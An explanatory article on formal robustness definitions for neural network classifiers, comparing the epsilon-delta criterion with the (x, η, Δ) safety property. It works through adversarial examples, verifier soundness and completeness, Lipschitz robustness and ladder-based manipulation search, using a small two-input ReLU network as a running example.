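# The epsilon-delta robustness criterion and the (x, eta, delta) safety property for neural network classifiers

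## Classifiers, adversarial examples and what a verifier proves

The epsilon-delta robustness criterion and the (x, η, Δ) safety property are two formal definitions of a neural network classifier's robustness to small input changes. Both belong to neural network verification, which tries to prove properties of trained networks rather than measure their performance on examples. The epsilon-delta criterion requires that whenever an input moves by at most ε, each output of the network moves by at most δ. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defines the safety property, which requires the predicted class to stay the same throughout a region η around an input x. A verifier explores this region with a set Δ of operations called manipulations.

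The two deltas are unrelated. Lower-case δ is a number, the largest allowed change in the output, while capital Δ is a set of operations, such as "make one pixel one step brighter". The capital is lost when people type the property's name as (x, eta, delta). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use δ for the distance between inputs and ε for the change in the output. Here, ε always refers to the input and δ to the output.

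### The classifier

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, and outputs one label from a fixed list. A feed-forward network does this in layers, with values passing one way from input to output. Each layer multiplies the incoming values by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights, and verification starts after training, with the weights fixed.

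The last layer outputs one score for each class (called a "logit" or "confidence" in other papers). The class with the highest score is the prediction. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes, so a margin close to 0 means that another class scored almost as high.

Many classifiers also put the scores through a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The outputs are positive and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the prediction, but it does change the size of the numbers, which matters when someone sets a tolerance δ on them.

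A very small network is enough to work with. It has two inputs, two hidden values and two classes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y1 = h1, y2 = h2

At the input x = (1, 0.5) the scores are y1 = 1.5 and y2 = 0.5, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 1. (Softmax would turn the scores into about 0.73 and 0.27.) With only two inputs, we can map all the predictions. The network predicts class 1 above the line x2 = 0 and class 2 below it, except where neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 is positive. There both scores are 0 and the classes tie, as they also do everywhere on the line. The point (1, 0.5) is 0.5 above the line. Verifiers exist because nobody can draw such a map for a photograph classifier with a hundred thousand inputs.

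### Distances and adversarial examples

Whether a change to an input is "small" depends on how distance is measured, and the literature mostly uses three distances. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. Moving from (1, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.1) changes the coordinates by 0.3 and 0.4, so the L1 distance is 0.7, the L2 distance is 0.5 and the L∞ distance is 0.4. In two dimensions, the points within ε of x form a diamond under L1, a disc under L2 and a square under L∞. Liu and colleagues note that L1 and L∞ are common in verification because they lead to linear constraints, which solvers handle well.

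The choice of norm matters much more for inputs with many coordinates than for inputs with two. An image might have 150,528 values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, gives an L∞ distance of about 0.004, an L2 distance of about 1.5 and an L1 distance of about 590.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same arithmetic in an early explanation of why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. It considers a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction that raises the score shifts it by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n, while the L∞ distance stays at ε. If the average weight size in the image example were 0.01, the invisible change would move the score by almost 6.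 The paper argues that ReLU and similar networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem.

An adversarial example is an input close to a given one that the network puts in a different class, though the true class has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to distinguish from the original by eye. They also compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.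 Adversarial examples therefore occupy small regions that random sampling around an image will mostly miss.

Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that the search could be done with little computation. Their fast gradient sign method calculates once how the training loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25 on the same kind of digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training on such images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

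Defences have improved since, but they lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, and adversarial examples still fool the defended models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 such models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, correctly classifies 93.6% of the unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

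The point (1, −0.1) lies 0.6 from (1, 0.5), and the small network gives it scores of 0.9 and 1.1, so the prediction changes to class 2. We can't say whether this point is an adversarial example, because nobody has specified the true classes of these points. Software can check that the prediction changes, since that depends only on the network, but judging whether the change is a mistake requires knowing the right label.

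### Queries and answers

A verification query has three parts: a condition on the inputs, a network, and a condition on the outputs. Liu and colleagues write it as the implication that if x lies in the set X, then f(x) lies in the set Y. For stability around a point, X is everything within ε of that point, and Y is the set of outputs in which the original class still has the highest score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a two-line proof that if the required class outscores every rival at every point of a region, then every point there gets that class. A verifier can therefore look for the smallest gap in the region between the required class's score and any rival's, and check whether it is above 0.

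Class 1 has the higher score for every input within L∞ distance 0.4 of (1, 0.5). In that square, x2 is at least 0.1 and x1 + x2 is at least 0.7, so y1 equals x1 + x2. The other score, y2, is either 0, which makes the gap at least 0.7, or x1 − x2, which makes the gap 2 × x2 and so at least 0.2. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of sampling could do. The claim is false for distance 0.6, where (1, −0.1) is a counterexample.

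Researchers run the same kind of query on much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest between verifiers, where each problem consists of a property, a network and a time limit. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The specification files describe counterexamples, such as "an input in this box for which some other class wins". A tool proves the property by showing that no such input exists, and refutes it by finding one. The remaining outcome is "unknown", and a tool that runs out of time scores the same as one that stops without an answer.

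A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property fails. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds and refutes every one that fails. Soundness alone is cheap, since a program that always answers "unknown" has it. (Definitions vary a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) makes genuine counterexamples part of soundness, whereas Liu and colleagues file them under completeness.)

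Incomplete verifiers can fail to prove a property that holds, usually because they approximate. Suppose a tool computes the range of each score separately over the 0.4 square. It finds y1 between 0.7 and 2.3, and y2 between 0 and 1.3. These ranges overlap, so the tool must answer "unknown", although the property holds. The lowest y1 occurs at (0.6, 0.1) and the highest y2 at (1.4, 0.1), and no single input produces both. Exact methods avoid this imprecision, but verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, as Katz and colleagues point out, and the running time of exact methods can grow very rapidly with network size.

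A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof because anyone can check it by running the network on it. There is no such quick test for a claimed proof, and the true answer to a hard query is often unknown. When tools in the competition disagree, the organisers therefore require the tool that claims a violation to produce a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also list SoundnessBench, a benchmark meant to catch tools that "prove" false properties. Its designers planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one, such as a false proof, loses 150.

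### Why attacks are not enough

Attacking a network is a form of testing. It is much faster than verification, but it can't put an upper bound on the number of failures. As Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a test that finds n bad inputs shows that at least n exist, while a security guarantee requires showing that at most n exist. A network may resist the fast gradient sign method but fail against a slower attack that the testers didn't try.

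Running an attack and a verifier on the same network shows the gap between their results. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with verification in mind and allowed L∞ changes of up to 2/255. The network classified 68.39% of the images correctly both before and under AutoAttack, and a verifier could prove this robustness for 65.08%. If ordinary misclassifications also count as failures, the true failure rate on those images lies in a narrow range between 31.61%, the share the network misclassified with or without an attack, and 34.92%, the share without a proof.

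The same researchers also had a "teacher" network, trained on adversarial examples without regard to verification. It did better under attack, with 72.41% of images surviving. The verifier then tried the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and could not prove robustness for any of them. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two networks despite this result, but the only evidence for that is attacks that failed, and a better attack could overturn it.

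### Why verifiers check stability

Engineers normally verify a program against a specification, which states what the program should do on every input. Some networks have something close to one. For example, the competition still uses ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. The networks take five inputs describing the aircraft's state, and ten properties have been written for them. Image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense, according to Huang and colleagues, because the ideal is to match what a human would see, and nobody knows how to write "this picture shows a stop sign" as a condition on pixel values.

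We can avoid this problem by checking a weaker property. Without defining a stop sign, we can choose an image whose class people agree on, assume that every image very close to it has the same class, and check that the network is stable there. Katz and colleagues recommend robustness properties because they are desirable for every network, so nobody has to devise new ones for each system.

In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) found no consensus on how to define robustness. They sorted the competing definitions by three choices: which altered inputs are admissible, how to limit their distance from the original, and what change in the network's behaviour counts as a failure. The epsilon-delta criterion and the safety property differ on the third choice. An output that moves by more than δ violates the criterion even if the predicted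 class stays the same, while the safety property concerns only the predicted class.

A proof that a network's classification is stable does not show that it is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and makes the same mistake on every nearby image, a sound verifier can prove that the classification is stable. Some definitions rule this out by requiring the true label throughout the region, but they work only for images that are already labelled. Each proof also covers only the region around one input. As Goodfellow and Papernot observe, nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs around which a classifier should be stable, and deciding how large each region should be is also difficult.

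## The epsilon-delta criterion and what it guarantees

A network f meets the epsilon-delta criterion at an input x if, for every input x′:

|x′ − x| ≤ ε implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The single bars stand for a distance between inputs and the double bars for a distance between outputs, so stating the property requires choosing two norms as well as ε and δ. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) calls the property standard robustness. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) calls it ε-δ-robustness and uses L∞ for both distances. With L∞ on the outputs, the condition means that every score stays within δ of its value at x.

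The small network gives the input (1, 0.5) scores of 1.5 and 0.5. If each coordinate changes by up to 0.2, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each change by up to 0.4. Both stay positive, so ReLU has no effect and the scores change by the same amounts. The first score rises by the full 0.4, to 1.9, at (1.2, 0.7), so 0.4 is the smallest δ that works for ε = 0.2. Every larger δ also works, so calling a network "epsilon-delta robust" means little without the values of ε and δ.

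The criterion resembles the definition of continuity in calculus, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes it as ε-δ-continuity at a point. But the criterion fixes both numbers in advance, while a function is continuous at x if, for every output tolerance, however small, we can then choose an input distance small enough to keep the output within that tolerance. Calculus textbooks also swap the letters, using ε for the output and δ for the input.

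Every ReLU network is continuous, so continuity can't distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. For example, a network that multiplies its single input by a million is continuous. Its output stays within 0.4 if the input moves by at most 0.0000004, but at ε = 0.2 the output can move by 200,000. The criterion doesn't imply continuity either, since a function that jumps by 0.1 at x and is otherwise flat meets it with δ = 0.4.

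### From scores to classes

Affeldt and colleagues write that the property can help to avoid misclassifying slightly altered images. It can do so only in combination with the margin, because its definition does not involve classes.

Suppose that the network predicts class c at x, and let j be any other class. With L∞ on the outputs, moving to x′ lowers the score of c by at most δ and raises the score of j by at most δ. Hence:

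f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) ≥ f_c(x) − f_j(x) − 2δ ≥ margin − 2δ

If the margin is greater than 2δ, the right-hand side is positive for every other class, so class c has the highest score at every input within ε of x. If the margin is exactly 2δ, another class could tie with c.

The rule needs the margin because an input may lie so close to a boundary that even a tiny change in the scores changes the class. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) similarly notes that when the bound is proportional to the input distance, in general only a constant of 0 keeps the classification stable, because any larger constant allows two nearby inputs to be classified differently.

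In the small network, ε = 0.2 gives δ = 0.4. The margin of 1 exceeds 2δ = 0.8, so the network predicts class 1 throughout the square. At ε = 0.3 the smallest δ is 0.6, and the rule is inconclusive because the margin would have to exceed 1.2. The class still never changes in this square, which lies inside the 0.4 square where class 1 always has the higher score. The rule allows for an input that lowers the first score by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6, but, as with the separately computed ranges, no single input does both. Around (1, 0.5), the rule proves that the class stays the same for every ε below 0.25, which is half the distance to the boundary.

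Other norms on the outputs change the rule. Under L1, the movements of all the scores add up to at most δ, so a fall in one score and a rise in another have to share that allowance, and a margin above δ is enough. Under L2, the fall and the rise together can reach at most √2 × δ. In the small network the smallest δ happens to be the same for all three norms, but the margin it calls for is different:

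| Norm on the outputs | Smallest δ at ε = 0.3 | Margin needed | Is a margin of 1 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.6 | above 1.2 | no |
| L2 | 0.6 | above 0.85 | yes |
| L1 | 0.6 | above 0.6 | yes |

L1 is not always the better choice, because it adds up the changes in all the scores. In a classifier with a thousand classes, its smallest δ may be far larger than the one for L∞.

The result also depends on whether δ limits the raw scores or the softmax probabilities. At (1, 0.5) the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27, a margin of 0.46. Within ε = 0.3 they move by at most 0.13, so the L∞ rule is enough to prove what it could not prove from the raw scores. The rule allows for one output falling while the other rises by the same amount, which is how two probabilities that add up to 1 always move.

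A small δ on raw scores doesn't by itself show that a network is robust, because δ depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing both scores of the small network by 10 leaves its predictions unchanged but reduces the smallest δ at ε = 0.2 from 0.4 to 0.04. The margin also drops from 1 to 0.1, so the rule gives the same answer. To compare two networks, we should therefore use the ratio of the margin to δ.

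Neither the criterion nor class invariance implies the other on a given network, but Wurm shows how to check either one by adding layers and checking the other on the new network. To check the criterion at ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.4, we can build a network with five outputs: y1 − 1.5, 1.5 − y1, y2 − 0.5, 0.5 − y2 and the constant 0.4. The constant is the highest output, or ties for highest, throughout the square exactly when neither score moves by more than 0.4. To check class invariance, we can add layers that sum the amounts by which rival scores exceed the required class's score. This total is 0 wherever the required class has the highest score. Class invariance therefore holds if the total is 0 at x and meets the criterion with δ = 0, provided that ties count in favour of the required class.

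### Local and global forms

Everything so far concerns a single input x. Local class invariance also requires choosing ε separately for each input. Katz and colleagues point out that a point deep inside a class should tolerate large changes, while even a tiny ε may be acceptable for a point near a boundary.

They therefore also define a global form of the criterion. With their letters swapped, a network is (ε, δ)-globally robust in an input region D if, for any two inputs in D at most ε apart, every score differs by less than δ. A single pair of numbers then covers infinitely many inputs. In the small network, whenever two inputs are at most 0.2 apart in L∞ distance, the values of x1 + x2 differ by at most 0.4, and so do those of x1 − x2. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so no score can differ by more than 0.4. The network is therefore (0.2, δ)-globally robust over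 the whole plane for any δ above 0.4.

Class invariance, by contrast, cannot hold around every input unless the network gives every input the same label. Consider the straight line from (1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5), divided into five steps of 0.2. If class invariance with ε = 0.2 held around every input, no step would change the class, so both ends would have the same class. But the small network predicts class 1 at one end and class 2 at the other. The same argument works for a smaller ε, with more steps. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019) make this argument in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*.

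The argument has two loopholes. The first is to allow ties. Wurm constructs a function that gives both classes equal scores in a strip between them, so that either counts as the prediction there, and notes that ordinary training does not produce such functions. The second is to break the chain of steps. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, describe earlier work that does this by splitting the inputs by categorical features and never counting inputs in different groups as close. The class must still stay constant within each group, which rules out any classifier whose decision depends on continuous values such as pixel brightness.

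Athavale and colleagues discuss two ways to relax global class invariance so that a useful classifier can satisfy it. The first adds a class, written ⊥, which the classifier returns when its two highest outputs are too close together, and relaxes the requirement at those inputs. The second, their own, requires the class to stay the same only around inputs whose highest softmax probability exceeds a threshold. They expect a good network to have low confidence near its boundaries, and a network that is confident there violates this definition.

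The small network satisfies this definition for ε = 0.2 with a threshold of 0.6. Moving an input by up to 0.2 changes the difference between the network's two scores by at most 0.4, and a difference of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of just under 0.6. Any input with a probability above the threshold therefore has a score difference greater than 0.4, so a move of up to 0.2 cannot change its class.

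A global epsilon-delta proof gives a similar guarantee through the 2δ rule. Once someone has proved δ for a whole region, anyone can run the network on an input from that region, read off the margin and compare it with 2δ. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.4, the input (1, 0.5) passes, since its margin is 1. The input (1, 0.3) has a margin of 0.6 and does not pass, so the proof leaves open whether its class could change. (The inputs within ε must also belong to the region, which needs attention at its edges.)

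The global form is much harder to verify because the solver has to handle two copies of the network at once. Katz and colleagues therefore recommended the local epsilon-delta form for now. They preferred it to local class invariance because it applies sensibly to any input, including one close to a decision boundary.

### Probabilities under the same letters

Some papers use the same two letters in a probabilistic definition. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) calls a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if its robust risk is at most δ. Robust risk is the probability that an input drawn from the data has a misclassified point within L2 distance ε. *Concave Certificates* (2026) repeats this as the standard definition of a robust classifier. In these papers, δ = 0.05 means at most 5% of inputs are vulnerable, but it does not limit how far any score may move.

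In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) use ε for the probability of failure and δ for the distance between inputs. They require that, for a random pair of nearby inputs, the outputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε. They argue that ordinary inputs come from a distribution, and a failure on a very unlikely input may not matter. They intend the definition for settings without an attacker, because an attacker searches for failures however rare they are.

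*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) defines a third variant, (ε, γ)-robustness, which requires the largest output change within ε of each input, averaged over the data, to be at most γ. If the output does not change around nine inputs out of ten and changes by up to 4 around the tenth, the average is 0.4. The network then satisfies this definition with γ = 0.4 but fails the epsilon-delta criterion with δ = 0.4 at the tenth input.

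### Lipschitz robustness

The criterion allows the same change δ for every input within ε, even for one that has barely moved. Casadio and colleagues also define Lipschitz robustness, where the allowance shrinks with the distance:

|x′ − x| ≤ ε implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L × |x′ − x|

Since the distance between the inputs is at most ε, the output can change by at most Lε. Lipschitz robustness therefore implies the epsilon-delta criterion with δ = Lε. The small network satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 2, which gives δ = 0.4 at ε = 0.2 and matches the direct calculation.

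The reverse implication fails because the criterion lets the output change by the full amount allowed after even a tiny change in the input. Casadio and colleagues also say that some models meet the criterion but are not Lipschitz robust for any L, because for any fixed L one can choose inputs close enough together to violate the inequality.

A function can meet the criterion at a point without satisfying a Lipschitz bound there for any constant L. For example, the square root of |x′| differs from its value at x = 0 by at most 1 whenever x′ is within 1 of 0, so it meets the criterion with ε = 1 and δ = 1. But at x′ = 0.0001 the output has changed by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in the input. This ratio grows without limit as x′ approaches 0, so no L can bound it.

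In a finite ReLU network, the change in output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs 0, so a network with n of them has at most 2^n combinations, as Katz and colleagues note in explaining why these networks are hard for solvers. Within each combination, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so its rate of change has a finite limit. The largest of these limits, L, is also finite because there are finitely many combinations. A straight line from x to x′ crosses a finite number of linear pieces, and the output changes by at most L times the length of the line within each piece, so the total change is at most L times the distance from x to x′. The argument also covers the networks that Casadio and colleagues trained, which use ReLU and then clamp the scores to the range from −100 to 100, because clamping only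 adds more linear pieces.

A weaker version of the remark does survive: for any L that we name in advance, some ReLU network meets the criterion and violates Lipschitz robustness with that L. Consider a network with a single input t:

f(t) = 0.4 × (ReLU(1000t) − ReLU(1000t − 1))

Its output rises from 0 to 0.4 as t goes from 0 to 0.001, and then stays at 0.4. Around t = 0 it meets the criterion with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.4, just as the first small network does around (1, 0.5). But it requires L = 400, compared with 2 for the first network. Making the rise steeper increases L further without affecting δ. So proving that a network meets the criterion doesn't limit how abruptly its output can change inside the region.

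The local form of Lipschitz robustness also has a limitation, since it compares inputs only with x, not with each other. Wurm gives the example of a function that returns its input when the input is rational and 0 otherwise. Around 0 the function is Lipschitz robust with L = 1, because its output is never larger in magnitude than its input, but it is discontinuous everywhere else. If the inequality holds around every input, the function is Lipschitz continuous in the usual sense, and the choice of ε no longer matters.

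In their experiments, Casadio and colleagues set ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. With these values, the Lipschitz condition limits the change in the output to 1, a tenth of what the epsilon-delta criterion allows. Part of the difference in difficulty they observed between the two properties may therefore come from their choice of constants.

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to verify Lipschitz robustness for a network that steers a small glider. They could not include the distance between the inputs in their query, so they used the epsilon-delta form with δ = L/ε instead. Lipschitz robustness implies a bound of L × ε. At ε = 0.001, one of the values they tested, L/ε is a million times larger than that bound. As they note, a counterexample to this weaker property also refutes Lipschitz robustness. But a proof of it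 provides very little evidence that the network is Lipschitz robust.

### Choosing between the criterion and class invariance

Casadio and colleagues compare the criterion with classification robustness, which is class invariance with the true label as the required class. Their argument for the criterion uses two hypothetical images of a handwritten 7, each with two possible outcomes after a small change. They do not fix a value of δ, but 10 percentage points gives the verdicts that they describe:

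| Probability of "7" before and after | New prediction | Criterion, δ = 10 points | Classification robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | 7 | met | met |
| 85% to 45% | 9 | violated | violated |
| 51% to 91% | 7 | violated | met |
| 51% to 49% | 9 | met | violated |

The two properties agree on the clear image but disagree on the ambiguous one, where Casadio and colleagues think the criterion is right both times. They think a small change to the pixels should not turn a nearly even split into near certainty, which classification robustness allows because 7 remains the top class. They consider the move from 51% to 49% harmless because the image was already ambiguous.

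The 2δ rule explains part of this pattern. At 85% the other classes share 15%, so the margin is at least 70 points. This is well above 2δ = 20 points, so an output that meets the criterion cannot change class. At 51% the margin may be as small as 2 points, and the rule does not guarantee that the class stays the same. The criterion and classification robustness can still disagree on clear images, because an output can fail the criterion without changing class. If the probability fell from 85% to 60%, the prediction would still be 7 and classification robustness would hold, but the criterion with δ = 10 points would fail.

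Their other objection is that classification robustness can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose that two training images with different labels lie less than 2ε apart. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so a classifier would have to give it both labels, which is impossible. The criterion avoids this contradiction because it compares the network's outputs with each other, not with the labels. But if the network meets the criterion at both images, their outputs can differ by at most 2δ, since each must be within δ of the output for the halfway image. With δ = 10 points, a network that gives one image a 99% probability of being a 7 and the other a 1% probability cannot meet the criterion at both without becoming less sure of at least one.

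How often this matters depends on the data. Classification robustness assumes that training inputs lie away from the boundaries. Casadio and colleagues concede that this assumption is usually valid, because most datasets give each input a single label. Their advice to avoid classification robustness where possible seems too strong for such datasets.

They extend the same advice to strong classification robustness, which requires the softmax probability of the true class to stay above a threshold throughout the region. Researchers introduced this property for training because a training procedure can raise a probability in small steps, while the choice of the highest score has no useful gradient. If the threshold is above 0.5, all the other classes together have less than half the probability, so the true class must have the highest probability and classification robustness follows. With a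 threshold of 0.4 it does not follow, since the true class might have 42% and a rival 45%.

The reverse does not hold either. If class 1 is the right label at (1, 0.5), the small network has classification robustness for every ε below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.52, a value from earlier work, strong classification robustness holds only for ε below about 0.46. In the remaining strip, the network still predicts class 1, but with a probability of 52% or less.

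Whether the ambiguous 7 supports the criterion depends on how the output is used. Suppose a machine sorts letters by the handwritten digits in the address and uses only the predicted class. The jump from 51% to 91% makes no difference, because the letter goes to the same place, but the slip from 51% to 49% sends it somewhere else. For this machine, class invariance gives the right result in both cases and the criterion gives the wrong one. If the machine sets aside uncertain letters for a person to read, the jump to 91% matters too, because the person no longer reads a doubtful letter.

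Verification research mostly takes the first view. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), for example, defines local robustness verification for classifiers as proving that the highest-scoring class stays the same within ε. This definition does not apply to the glider that Kessler and colleagues studied, because its network has no classes, only a single output that shifts the glider's centre of mass. Robustness for that network has to be defined as a limit on how much the output changes.

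Class invariance is also easier to specify because it needs no δ. Katz and colleagues prefer the ε-δ criterion but leave open how to choose ε and δ and which inputs to test. A δ on softmax probabilities can at least be read as a change in probability. On raw scores, a δ that is reasonable for one network may be far too strict or too loose for another.

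## The (x, eta, delta) safety property and what it guarantees

The epsilon-delta criterion limits how far the scores may move, and it settles the class only when the margin is large enough. The safety property concerns the class itself. Huang and colleagues write it as

N, η, Δ ⊨ x

which means that the network N is safe for the input x with respect to the region η and the manipulations Δ. The triple (x, η, δ) does not appear in their paper. They do use a lower-case δ, but it stands for a single manipulation from the set Δ. Since δ already means the output tolerance here, we will write m for a single manipulation.

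The paper defines two kinds of safety. General safety requires the network to assign the same class at every point of η. Safety with respect to manipulations, the property in the formula, requires this only at the points that a search can reach in steps. A computer can check those points with finitely many runs of the network. Most of the theory is about when this finite check is enough to decide safety for the whole of η.

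### The region η and general safety

An input's activation in a layer is the list of values it produces there. In the small network, the input (1, 0.5) has the activation (1.5, 0.5) in the hidden layer. The region η is a set of activations in one layer, either the input layer or a hidden one, and it must contain the activation of x. The network is generally safe for x and η if every activation in η leads to the same class as x.

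When η consists of all inputs within ε of x, general safety is the class invariance that most verifiers check. Huang and colleagues note that it corresponds to pointwise robustness in earlier work. The small network is generally safe at (1, 0.5) for the L∞ square of radius 0.4, but not for the square of radius 0.6, which contains the differently classified point (1, −0.1).

The definition assumes that a human observer would assign every point in η the same class as x. Huang and colleagues concede that such a region is difficult, if not impossible, to define precisely. The check does not use this assumption, since it only compares the network's predictions with each other, but interpreting a failed check does. If all points in η share one true class and the network gives two of them different classes, at least one prediction must be wrong, but if η crosses a real boundary between classes,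 both predictions may be correct.

In the small network, choosing the square of radius 0.6 as η means assuming that (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.1) have the same true class. If the network classifies (1, 0.5) correctly, then (1, −0.1) is an adversarial example.

The assumption is harder to apply in a hidden layer. People can see whether two photographs show the same thing, but they can't tell whether two lists of activations deserve the same label. The first hidden layer of even a small digit classifier can have 21,632 values. The best anyone can do is find images that produce those activations and judge the images.

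### Manipulations

The region usually contains infinitely many points, so a search must move through it in finitely many steps. A manipulation m maps an activation to another in the same layer by changing some or all of its values. Huang and colleagues intend manipulations to model changes such as bad camera angles, scratches and weather, and leave the choice of manipulations to the user.

The formal definitions depend on a manipulation only through the box between its starting point a and its endpoint m(a). The box contains every point whose coordinates all lie between the corresponding coordinates of a and m(a). For example, lowering both coordinates of (1, 0.5) by 0.4 gives (0.6, 0.1), and the box is the square with these two points as opposite corners. Lowering only the second coordinate gives (1, 0.1), and the box is a line segment.

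The manipulations available at a point form a valid set if their boxes together surround the point on all sides. Moving one coordinate at a time is not enough. In two dimensions, the moves right, left, up and down give four line segments that form a cross, which leaves the diagonal directions open. Adding the four diagonal moves fills in the square. In the paper's experiments, each manipulation lowers each selected coordinate by one step, raises it by one step or leaves it unchanged, and must change at least one of them. That gives 8 manipulations for two coordinates and 3^n − 1 for n coordinates.

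Validity is a stricter requirement than examples like scratches and weather suggest. To cover the space around a point, a valid set must include, for each combination of increases and decreases in the coordinates, a manipulation that changes every coordinate in the matching direction. With n coordinates there are 2^n combinations, so the set needs at least 2^n manipulations. For a 28 × 28 digit image in which every pixel can vary, that is about 10^236, far more than a list of rotations and scratches would provide.

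The boxes also contain images that natural changes would not produce. The box between a photograph and a slightly rotated copy contains every image in which each pixel independently takes a value between its values in those two images. Almost none of these images is a rotation of the photograph. The definitions work best for steps along coordinates, which is also how the paper uses them.

### Ladders and total variation

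A ladder is a path through η that starts at the activation of x. Each step is a valid manipulation, and the path never visits a point twice. It ends when the next step would leave η. The paper describes the points as being in increasing order, which means the order in which the path visits them, not the size of any value.

One path is not enough, so the definition of safety uses a set of ladders that meets two conditions:

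- The set is complete if, at every point of every ladder, each valid manipulation has a ladder that continues with it. The ladders then form a tree with x at the root and a branch for every possible step.
- The set is covering if the boxes of the steps available along the ladders together contain all of η.

Taken literally, completeness requires ladders that can't exist, because some steps leave η and others return to a point already on the path. The sensible reading is that a step out of η ends the ladder, and that the search can skip a step that returns to an earlier point because it has already run the network on that point.

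The next definition counts class changes. Each step of a ladder scores 1 if the class changes and 0 if it doesn't, and the final step out of η doesn't count. The total variation of the region is the largest sum that any ladder reaches:

V = max over all ladders of (number of steps at which the class changes)

The network is safe for x with respect to η and Δ if V = 0 for a complete and covering set of ladders. Huang and colleagues call a region that meets this condition a 0-variation.

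Safety with respect to manipulations means that every point the search can visit has the same class as x. Every ladder starts at x, so if V = 0, every point on every ladder has the class of x. If some visited point has a different class, the class must have changed on the way there, so V is at least 1.

### Four step sizes in the small network

Let η be the L∞ square of radius 0.6 around (1, 0.5), where x1 runs from 0.4 to 1.6 and x2 from −0.1 to 1.1. The network predicts class 2 in the strip where x2 is below 0. The manipulations are the eight moves that change one or both coordinates by a fixed step.

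With a step of 0.4, the search can reach the values 0.6, 1 and 1.4 for x1 and the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for x2. A step beyond these values leaves the square. All nine points have class 1, so V = 0 and the network counts as safe with respect to these manipulations, although (1, −0.1) lies in η and has class 2. With a step of 0.2, the search finds this counterexample by moving from (1, 0.5) through (1, 0.3) and (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.1).

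| Step | Points visited | Lowest x2 visited | Visited points of class 2 | Safe with respect to these steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | −0.1 | 3 | no |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.1 | 0 | yes |
| 0.3 | 25 | −0.1 | 5 | no |
| 0.2 | 49 | −0.1 | 7 | no |

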